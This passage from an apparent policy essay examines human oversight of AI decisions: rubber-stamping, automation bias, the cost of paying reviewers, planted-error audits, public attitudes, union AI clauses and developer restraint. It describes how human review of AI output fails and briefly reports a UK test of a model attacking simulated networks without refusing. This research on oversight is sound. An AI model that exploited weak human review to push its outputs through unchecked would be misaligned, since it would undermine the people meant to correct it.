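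An expiry date reverses that advantage, because opponents can then end the rule by blocking its renewal. That is reasonable where a strong union or profession benefits from the rule and can campaign to keep it. Criminal defendants and psychiatric patients have much less influence in a legislature, so a rule that protects them should stay in force until legislators repeal it, with a compulsory review every few years.

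## When the required human becomes a formality

A rule requiring a person to make a decision can remain in force without protecting anyone, because the person may approve whatever the software recommends. SB 947 and Article 22 of the GDPR both depend on how much that person contributes, which a signature doesn't show. Santander's hybrid roles, in which AI does the work and a person supervises, have the same weakness.

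Policy scholar Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict only decisions that software makes alone, so an agency can comply by *rubber-stamping*, or having an official approve every output without really reviewing it. Stricter policies require "meaningful" review, in which the official can overrule the system, understands how it works and considers other information. Green argues that people are bad at this kind of review, and that requiring it gives agencies false confidence in flawed systems and leaves frontline staff to take the blame for the systems' mistakes.

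Courts were rubber-stamping some requests before they had AI to defer to. When a debt collector sues and the defendant doesn't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The paper's audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

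### Two hundred cases a day

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide claims and requires an officer to approve each decision. She gets 200 cases a day. At two minutes each, they take six hours and forty minutes. The software gets 1% of cases wrong, so she receives an average of two wrong decisions a day, or 440 in a year of 220 working days.

| Share of errors she catches | Wrong decisions that pass each day | Each year |
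|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 44 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 220 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 308 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 396 |
| None | 2.0 | 440 |

A catch rate of 30% is realistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

The table leaves out the mistakes the officer adds. She also sees 198 correct decisions a day, and if she overturns 1% of them, she adds about two errors while removing 0.6. At a detection rate of 30%, her review improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than one correct decision in 330.

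She also has good reason to defer to the software. Suppose each claim needs a yes or a no, and she would get 90% of them right on her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to the software's, she would disagree with it about 22 times a day, and the software would be right in about 20 of those cases. Unless she knows something the software doesn't, her best guess when they disagree is that she is wrong.

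Approving the software's recommendations is also safer for her career. If she approves a wrong one, she can point out that the software made the same mistake, but she alone is responsible if she overrules a correct one.

### What the experiments found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

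The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the most alarming figures, an older one by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

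Recent experiments have mostly found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, their first estimate and the AI's fell on opposite sides of a 25% threshold, and they switched to the AI's side. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Time pressure didn't make the wrong switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

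*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. This is hardly reassuring for the benefits agency, where 99 of every 100 outputs are correct.

The choice of participants seems to affect whether a study finds automation bias. Of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts doing something close to their real job.

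How well people catch an AI's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the reporting rules. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error caught fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A benefits officer who must write a justification for each override faces a similar deterrent.

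People and AI can do better together. Worledge and colleagues gave 66 law students default-judgment requests to review. The group did half its reviews with an AI assistant that cited passages in the case file, and half without it. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging whether the requirements were met and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although those differences could be due to chance.

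That last comparison matters most for a human-decision requirement, because a person with AI may do better than a person without it and still do worse than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. The physicians were consulting the model rather than reviewing its finished diagnoses, but they gained very little from advice that was better than their own judgment.

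In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more than 1% of the time, so the reviewers probably did better than they would at the agency. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more people's judgments didn't help. If each reviewer is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority will probably miss it too.

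### Why careful review gets more expensive

An employer might try to solve this by paying for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes prohibitively expensive as AI improves. Suppose a careful check catches every error but takes effort that the benefits officer values at $1, and her employer can see only whether the final decision was right. If she gets a bonus for each correct decision, she collects it 99% of the time without checking. Checking raises her chance by one percentage point, so the bonus must reach $100 before checking is worthwhile.

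A $10 bonus would be enough at an error rate of 10%, but at 0.1% the bonus would have to be $1,000. The officer earns it on every correct decision, so at a 1% error rate the agency would pay her $20,000 a day for $200 worth of effort.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The software errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), so the final decision is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). Her effort affects her pay only through the term p × q(e), which shrinks as p falls. If her pay rises in proportion to accuracy, it must grow at least as fast as 1/p to keep her working. Yin and colleagues also prove that no scheme based only on accuracy avoids this problem, but the minimum pay needed grows much more slowly under more complicated schemes. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, cutting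 the error rate from 1% to 0.01% doubles that minimum but multiplies the proportional bonus by 100.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about pay and effort. Most nurses and judges care about more than that, but even conscientious people get bored. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* argues that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

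The agency may not want careful review. If the officer catches 30% of errors, she spends about 11 hours reviewing for each one she catches. If a wrongly refused claim costs the agency less than those hours of her time, it saves money by letting the error through, even though the claimant might lose her home. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a financial brief with nine figures. If each figure takes three minutes to check and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking them all saves time only when more than 4.5% of such briefs contain an error.

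According to the Wharton article, rational managers may respond by delaying adoption, removing the human and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. Where the law requires a human, managers can't openly remove her, so the cheapest option is to keep her and expect little of her.

### What can make review real

A reviewer needs something to check the output against. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways of helping people check facts, and only showing them search results and evidence significantly raised their accuracy. The citations in the court experiment worked in a similar way, but they help only with errors that the file reveals. If an employer recorded the wrong wage for a claimant, the officer could read every cited page and still approve the wrong benefit. To catch the error, she would need to phone the claimant, which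 takes more than two minutes.

Another remedy is to have the officer record her decision before she sees the software's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a version in which a second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also did about 12 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. These results come from recombining more than 41,000 past judgments from ten datasets, so nobody has yet shown that the method works as well in a real office.

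The AI in those datasets was right 77% of the time. At the benefits agency, where officers are right 90% of the time and the software is right 99% of the time, the method would correct about 1.6 of the software's two daily errors and introduce two new ones. The officers would have to be right about 91% of the time for the method to reduce total errors. Recording decisions first is still useful because it lets an auditor see whether the officer has views of her own.

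Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. If ten of the officer's 200 cases contained a planted error and she earned $20 for each one she caught, careful checking would earn her an average of $1 a case, however rarely the software failed. The bonuses would cost the agency at most $200 a day. She would also see errors in about 6% of cases instead of 1%, which should make her less likely to overlook them. Airport screening machines already project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

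The proof requires that reviewers can't tell planted errors from ordinary cases, and the agency would have to remove any that reviewers missed before they reached a claimant. Paying reviewers also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants and saw no improvement, though the bonus was only 75 pence.

A cap on caseloads gives people time to check each case. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took about 14 minutes on each. At that speed the benefits officer could review 28 cases a day, and the agency would need seven officers to do her job. Students working without AI, who had up to ten minutes per case, rejected 73% of the cases with the most serious defects. The court had rejected none of the six such cases in a sample of 92. But the students also had a checklist and fresh training, so extra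 time explains only part of the difference. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who took longer were barely more accurate.

Regulators often look at how many recommendations people override, since a rate of zero suggests rubber-stamping, but Green warns that this rate can mislead. If an algorithm makes two wrong recommendations a day, a perfect officer would override two, but so would an officer who picked two at random. If an officer overrode 20, at least 18 of the overrides would be wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges often override algorithms, and that people with algorithmic advice still predict less accurately than the algorithm alone.

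In a better audit, someone decides a random sample of cases again from scratch, including cases the officer approved. The sample has to be large, because if she catches 30% of errors, 1,000 of her approvals will contain only about seven wrong decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an auditor could also check whether the system responds to the reviewer's reasons and whether each outcome can be traced to someone who understood it and could have changed it.

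Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would have to approve both before the agency could use the algorithm.

### When to reserve the task instead

If a rule is meant to have a person make the judgment, improving the review may not achieve that. An officer who sensibly defers to the software in 11 of every 12 disagreements is mostly passing on its decisions. A legislature that objects on principle to software sentencing people should therefore keep judges from seeing the software's recommended sentence.

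Reserving a task for humans is also more reliable than having them review AI output when they have nothing to check it against, as with a prediction that someone will reoffend. Reservation works best where outsiders can see a breach, as with the ban on self-service petrol, so it is easier to enforce in a courtroom than on an official who writes decisions alone.

Reserving a task also keeps people competent to do it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model from Singh and colleagues in which people learn from the cases where AI fails, so better AI gives them fewer chances to learn. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from AI to keep their unaided skill. If so, a hospital that wants reviewers who could read scans themselves would save little by automating the reading. The estimate assumes that people learn less from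 checking a correct output than from working out why a wrong one failed.

If the benefits agency reserved claim decisions for officers who are right 90% of the time, they would make 20 wrong decisions per 200 claims, compared with two if the software decided alone. If they needed 14 minutes a case, the agency would also have to pay seven officers or let claimants wait.

Under a cheaper rule, software would make the initial decision, and an officer who doesn't see its reasoning would decide any appeal. But most people who need an appeal may never ask for one. In Los Angeles, for example, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. So the agency would also have to have officers decide a random sample of unchallenged claims from scratch.

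## Public attitudes, professional norms and union contracts

A benefits agency could more easily keep a rule reserving decisions for human officers if the officers and claimants supported it. People who care enough about having a person do a task may keep AI out of it without a law. Surveys suggest that Americans feel that strongly about fairly few jobs.

### What people object to

Friis and Riley's *Performance or Principle* (2025) surveyed 2,357 US adults to separate objections to AI based on its performance from objections based on principle. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for AI that did the job better than a person and cost less, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The survey collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations.

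The public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI did the work better and at lower cost. Many objections were therefore to the quality or cost of AI's work. But in 12% of occupations, people found automation morally repugnant, and better, cheaper AI didn't change their minds. On a seven-point scale of repugnance, automating the work of clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64 and administrative law judges 5.62, compared with 2.17 for file clerks.

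That leaves about 30% of occupations that people didn't want to automate even with better AI, but didn't find repugnant to automate. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), an article about the study, gives nuclear reactor operators and bakers as examples. Respondents may have doubted that software could run a reactor better than its operators do, in which case their objection was still about performance. Or they may have had a moral objection too mild to count as repugnance. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, so the share of jobs that people would reserve for humans on principle could be well above 12%.

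Each occupation received only about 25 ratings. The gap between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be chance, but the relative order of clergy and childcare workers is unreliable. The occupations that people want to protect tend to pay more and employ disproportionate numbers of white workers and women. Friis and Riley warn that public resistance could therefore widen economic and racial inequality while narrowing the gap between men and women.

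Support is much higher for using current AI to augment human work, which some 94% of respondents favoured. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues at Stanford (2025) asked 1,500 workers about tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1% of the tasks, the people who do them favoured automation, even after considering the risk to their jobs. That figure isn't comparable with the 30% because it counts tasks rather than occupations, and an accountant may want data entry automated without wanting the whole occupation automated.

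People can also object to a particular use of AI within a field. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions opposed that use in particular, but this belief had little bearing on their views of the other uses. The best predictor of support overall was whether someone thought AI in general was beneficial.

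Americans' objections to particular uses of AI also partly reflect a general feeling about AI. For *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, de Mello and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Americans about several applications, which a 2026 summary of the study lists as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, and most of these opponents said they would still object if it proved beneficial. People who objected to one use tended to object to the others. This is consistent with Friis and Riley's findings, which compare jobs rather than people, because someone who dislikes all AI can still object more to its use as a priest than as a filing clerk.

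De Mello and colleagues also found that people with a moral objection usually gave practical reasons for it. A company that improves its AI's accuracy in response to customer complaints may therefore find that customers still object.

### What the answers leave out

Survey respondents can easily reserve a job for humans because they don't have to pay for it. Friis and Riley told people that the better AI would cost less, but didn't offer them a specific saving or ask whether they would accept the automation of their own occupations. Riley expects that people may become less comfortable once automation "actually starts happening". The survey could also overstate future opposition, if people who now recoil from AI childcare encounter a version that their neighbours use and like.

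De Mello and colleagues also measured behaviour. They invited earlier participants back, 75 days later in one case and 573 in another, for a task in which using AI would have helped them. Participants whose moral opposition had been one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, used AI 42% less. So the attitude lasts, and people will forgo a benefit because of it. But moral opposition may not account for the whole difference, since people who dislike AI may also have had less practice with it.

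### How disapproval changes what people do

Disapproval of AI keeps it out of a workplace only if other people can see when someone uses it and that person risks losing something, such as a colleague's respect, a customer or a professional licence.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether workers use AI recommendations differently when an evaluator can see how often they follow them. He hired 450 freelancers to sort images into categories. They answered, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would pick 30% of them for another session at double pay. For one group, the evaluator saw only each worker's accuracy. For another, the evaluator also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer.

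Workers whose switching was private changed their answer to match the AI's in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers whose switching was visible. Accuracy in the visible group fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers in that group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to follow the AI.

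Almog had told all the workers that the evaluator would judge only how accurate they were likely to be next time with the same AI. He also told a third group that the evaluator knew about their good record on the platform, but they held back from following the AI just as much. They seem to have feared that following it would make them look unsure of their own judgment. When Almog let workers choose which trait their public feedback would emphasise, the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled if the feedback also disclosed their AI use.

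Their fear had some basis. When Almog had returning workers rate each other, they marked someone down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. But if his percentages all refer to the same set of images, following those three recommendations would have produced nearly two more correct answers, so the worker would still have been rated higher overall.

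Nobody in the experiment considered sorting images sacred human work. Stigma of this kind affects only the AI use that other people can see, so it can discourage harmless and useful help while missing a therapist who drafts her advice with a chatbot at home. It could also make human review less accurate. If the benefits agency showed supervisors how often each officer agreed with the software, an officer might sometimes overrule it to look independent, and she would usually be wrong.

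Disapproval affects professionals as well as freelancers. Almog cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged a colleague who relied on generative AI to have weaker clinical skills. Managers may hold back for other reasons. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Those who read about AI's power to displace workers scaled back their plans to adopt it, but they also scaled back their staffing plans.

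A profession can go beyond disapproval and take away a member's right to practise. The best-known penalties involving AI so far have been for bad work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, but he wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself. Such a norm requires lawyers to check their citations but gives them no reason to keep AI out of a brief once the citations are sound.

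### Paying for human work

Customers can support a norm by paying more for work that a person did. Riley says that people in some markets care about how a product was made as well as its price. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) found that people rated the same artwork lower when they believed AI had made it. Since 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors put a "Human Authored" mark on books that a person wrote, with AI allowed only for minor jobs such as checking spelling.

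Unlike a ban, a label lets people who don't care about AI use buy the cheaper product. The difficulty is that much creative work has a fixed cost. Suppose a picture book costs $8,000 to illustrate by hand and almost nothing with AI. If the publisher sells 10,000 copies, hand illustration adds 80 cents to the cost of each. If only 2,000 buyers insist on human pictures and the publisher makes a separate edition for them, it adds $4 to each of their copies. If those buyers will pay at most $2 extra, the publisher will drop the edition unless there are at least 4,000 of them. So as some buyers stop caring, human work gets more expensive for the rest.

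Labels also give sellers a reason to cheat. A publisher that passed off AI pictures as handmade would save the $8,000 and still collect the premium, and buyers couldn't tell by looking at the page. Checking drafts would help until AI could produce convincing ones. The problem hardly arises where customers watch the person work, as at a concert or a barber's, so human work of that kind may not need a label.

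These are reasons to expect a market for human-made goods, perhaps a durable one. But surveys and art ratings can't show how large it would be, because people who answer questions about childcare or rate art in an experiment don't have to act on their answers.

### Contracts that an arbitrator can enforce

A union contract makes a norm binding and sets a penalty for breaking it. Three American unions have recently agreed to contracts that limit AI or automation, all of which run until 2030.

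| | Screenwriters | Film and television actors | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires | May 1, 2030 | June 30, 2030 | September 30, 2030 |
| Main limits | AI can't count as a writer, and a studio can't make a writer use it | A fully AI-generated performer must bring "significant additional value" | No automation or AI in clerical work, and at least one union worker per yard gantry crane |
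| Added in the latest round | Notice when a studio licenses scripts to train AI | The "value" test, damages and consent for AI dubbing | The ban on automating clerical work, and a framework for semi-automated cranes |

The writers' terms protect them mostly through rules about pay. Suppose a studio has AI draft a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it, hoping to pay only for a rewrite. Under the 2023 terms, as the Writers Guild of America East summarises them, the studio must tell her that AI wrote the draft and treat her as the first writer, so the draft doesn't reduce her fee. She may use AI herself if the studio agrees. The provisions don't expressly forbid a studio from filming a script that no person wrote.

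The 2026 contract kept these protections and added little. According to the WGA (2026), a studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union, which can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The contract does not give writers a right to a share of the licensing money.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got more. Its previous contract already required producers to give notice and bargain before using a "synthetic", an AI-generated performer who looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as any particular one. Many people expected the union to demand that producers pay an actor's wage into a fund when they used a synthetic. This "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, would have been an automation tax collected by the union. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it.

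The producers instead accepted the test of "significant additional value". A producer must show that a synthetic performer adds such value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who must consent and be paid. If the producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the actor's wage, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

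Nobody defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic to take about a month, and argues that the "uncertainty is itself a deterrent". That is plausible for a producer who thinks of using a synthetic halfway through a shoot, but one who plans it from the start can hold the talks while the crew builds the sets. The uncertainty will also shrink after the first few rulings, which could favour either side.

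The definition also excludes performers voiced by a real person, so a studio could generate a character's face and body, hire one voice actor and avoid the test. Other clauses are stricter. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a producer will need an actor's consent before using a digital replica to dub the performance into another language. Producers also can't use replicas during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. A strike would have little force if studios could carry on with copies of the strikers.

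More than 90% of voting members approved the actors' four-year contract with studios and streamers, though only about 19% of those eligible voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). These contracts usually last three years. The studios asked for a fourth year, and the union agreed once they had offered enough in return (SAG-AFTRA, 2026, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*). In October, members also ratified four-year contracts for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). Four years is a long time to leave AI rules unchanged at the present rate of progress, and arbitrators will have to apply wording from 2026 to the systems of 2030.

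### What the dockworkers gave up

The dockworkers had the most bargaining power. In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work for three days, and cargo piled up at 36 ports. According to Husch Blackwell's *Strike Averted* (2025), the union and the employers settled six days before a second strike was due. They signed the final contract in March 2025.

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) had declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. But the contract it signed protects existing jobs and sets out how ports can bring in semi-automated cranes. A worker may operate a crane remotely if she oversees the whole handling process. The contract does ban automation, AI and quantum computing outright in clerical functions,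 according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*.

An employer that breaks the contract may have to pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. If a clerk costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, a terminal that broke the contract to automate could still save money if it replaced more than about 24 clerks, unless an arbitrator ordered it to stop or the union struck again.

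American ports have automated slowly. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States* counts six automated terminals in 2025, three on each coast, or 7.1% of the country's container terminals. The three on the East Coast automate only the storage yard. The paper lists union opposition as one of several obstacles, so union contracts alone don't explain the slow pace.

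A firm that limits automation on its own can lose business to its rivals. These agreements prevent that among the employers that sign them, since the main studios bargain together and the dock contract covers about 35 ports. Unions can also check how much work is automated more easily than rival firms can, because they have members inside every firm. A dock clerk knows whether a person or a program checked the containers, and an actor can see who is on the set. Writers have a harder time telling where a draft came from, so they needed the rule on disclosure.

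A union bargains for its members, so it can give up a limit on AI in exchange for better pay or pensions. Members may be right to prefer that trade, even if audiences or shippers wanted something else. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, so a new studio with no union agreement could make an entire film with synthetic performers.

### When norms give way

Disapproval can lead people to hide their use of AI without stopping it. Almog cites a study in which people at a university under-reported their AI use. The AI recommendations in his experiment left a record, as they do in many hospitals and courts, but an employer has no such record when an employee pastes a report into a chatbot on her phone.

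Hidden AI use makes resistance to AI hard to measure. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes an April survey for the AI company Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 29% of employees admitted to undermining their employer's AI strategy. Some refused to use the company's tools or deliberately produced bad work to discredit them. Others entered company information into unapproved public AI tools. The 29% therefore includes both people who want less AI at work and people who broke the rules to use a different AI.

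A large price gap is probably the greater threat. Suppose a family finds AI childcare repugnant and pays $1,500 a month for a nursery. If AI childcare were legal and cost $1,400 a month, refusing it would cost the family $1,200 a year. If it cost $100 a month, refusing it would cost $16,800 a year, more than a quarter of a $60,000 income. Many families would then use the service, and some would decide that it had never been so bad. Others would still object to it and feel guilty, which is worse for them than being barred from the service or using it without guilt.

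Norms also change between generations. Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance was a wicked gamble on a death, but by the end of the century buying it was a mark of a responsible father. Children who learn to read with an AI tutor may find it odd that anyone objected to one. But familiarity with AI doesn't always make people comfortable with it. In the survey for Writer, 44% of the youngest workers admitted undermining their employer's AI strategy, well above the overall rate. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that workers' fear of losing their jobs rises with the hours they spend using AI, and is greatest among those who use it for the core of their work, such as programming.

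### Could anger over jobs support wider limits?

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, want to use that fear to build support for an international ban on research into the most advanced AI, a ban they think humanity may need to survive. Other philosophers had suggested waiting for AI accidents and using them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that the accidents may never come, or may come too late, and that companies can dismiss a small one as a glitch. They argue that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and would also bring in unions, which are used to organising across borders, and small businesses that AI threatened to ruin.

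Sterri and Skjelbred argue that for this to work, the job losses must come fast. If they come slowly, governments can buy off the discontented a few at a time, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not retraining. The authors accept the uncomfortable implication that people who want the ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften it, such as a basic income or a tax on AI.

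They raise most of the objections themselves. The plan harms workers for the sake of a benefit that may never arrive. Sudden unemployment could lead to an authoritarian government instead of a ban, or increase the number of skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI. Dangerous systems might be built before the job losses happen. Workers are also unlikely to follow campaigners if they learn that the campaigners helped put them out of work, so the plan might work only if it stayed secret.

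Sterri and Skjelbred answer the objection about timing by arguing that developers need revenue to attract investors, so AI will probably displace many workers before it can threaten everyone. That argument has some force, though a developer can also use its best systems internally before it sells them. Sterri and Skjelbred defend the harm to workers by pointing out that society generally lets firms replace people with machines, partly because nearly everyone gains in the long run. The comparison is weak because their plan needs displaced workers to suffer enough to protest, whereas a firm that automates to cut its costs would lose nothing if a basic income made its former clerks comfortable.

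The evidence so far also fits the slow case better than the fast one. In the American payroll figures, employers mostly kept their existing staff and hired fewer young people, and graduates who aren't hired have no workplace to organise. Fear could still outpace job losses, as Hartley and colleagues found, and Sterri and Skjelbred think expecting mass unemployment might be enough to mobilise people.

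The greater difficulty is that powerful unions may not use their power to stop a technology. The dockworkers could close the ports of half a continent, but they used that power to protect their members' jobs and accepted the new cranes. If AI companies offered displaced workers a generous income, a labour movement might well accept it, and the research that Sterri and Skjelbred want to stop would continue.

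## Restraint by AI developers

The companies that do this research could also hold some of it back themselves. A developer can prohibit a particular *use* of its model in its contracts with customers. It can leave out a *capability* by changing what it trains the model on. It can withhold a *release* by keeping a finished model or a discovery private, or stop *development* of anything more powerful.

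### Refusing a use: weapons and surveillance

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, ruled out two uses in its contracts with the Pentagon: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, calling it incompatible with democratic values. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was about performance. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable for them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve the technology.

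In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term on February 26, a day before his deadline. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and three days later an official ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

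The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth had also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Courts have disagreed about whether he could do this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the contractor ban and a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate law. Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On October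 13 Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic has kept its limits, but they apply only to Claude. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reports that by May 1 eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had learned that relying on any one partner was irresponsible. A future supplier that wants to refuse a use will therefore have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

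### Leaving out a capability: hacking

To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* how much this affected the model's performance on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
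|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement, or about a sixth of it. They don't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially, since the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. But anyone who wanted the missing skill could download DeepSeek's model instead.

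In December the AI Security Institute, a British government body, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only under restrictions so that it can block dangerous requests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model refused none of the tasks. Moonshot's cuts therefore left Kimi with a capability that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to monitor, though the test doesn't establish that Kimi could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

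### Withholding a release: broken cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

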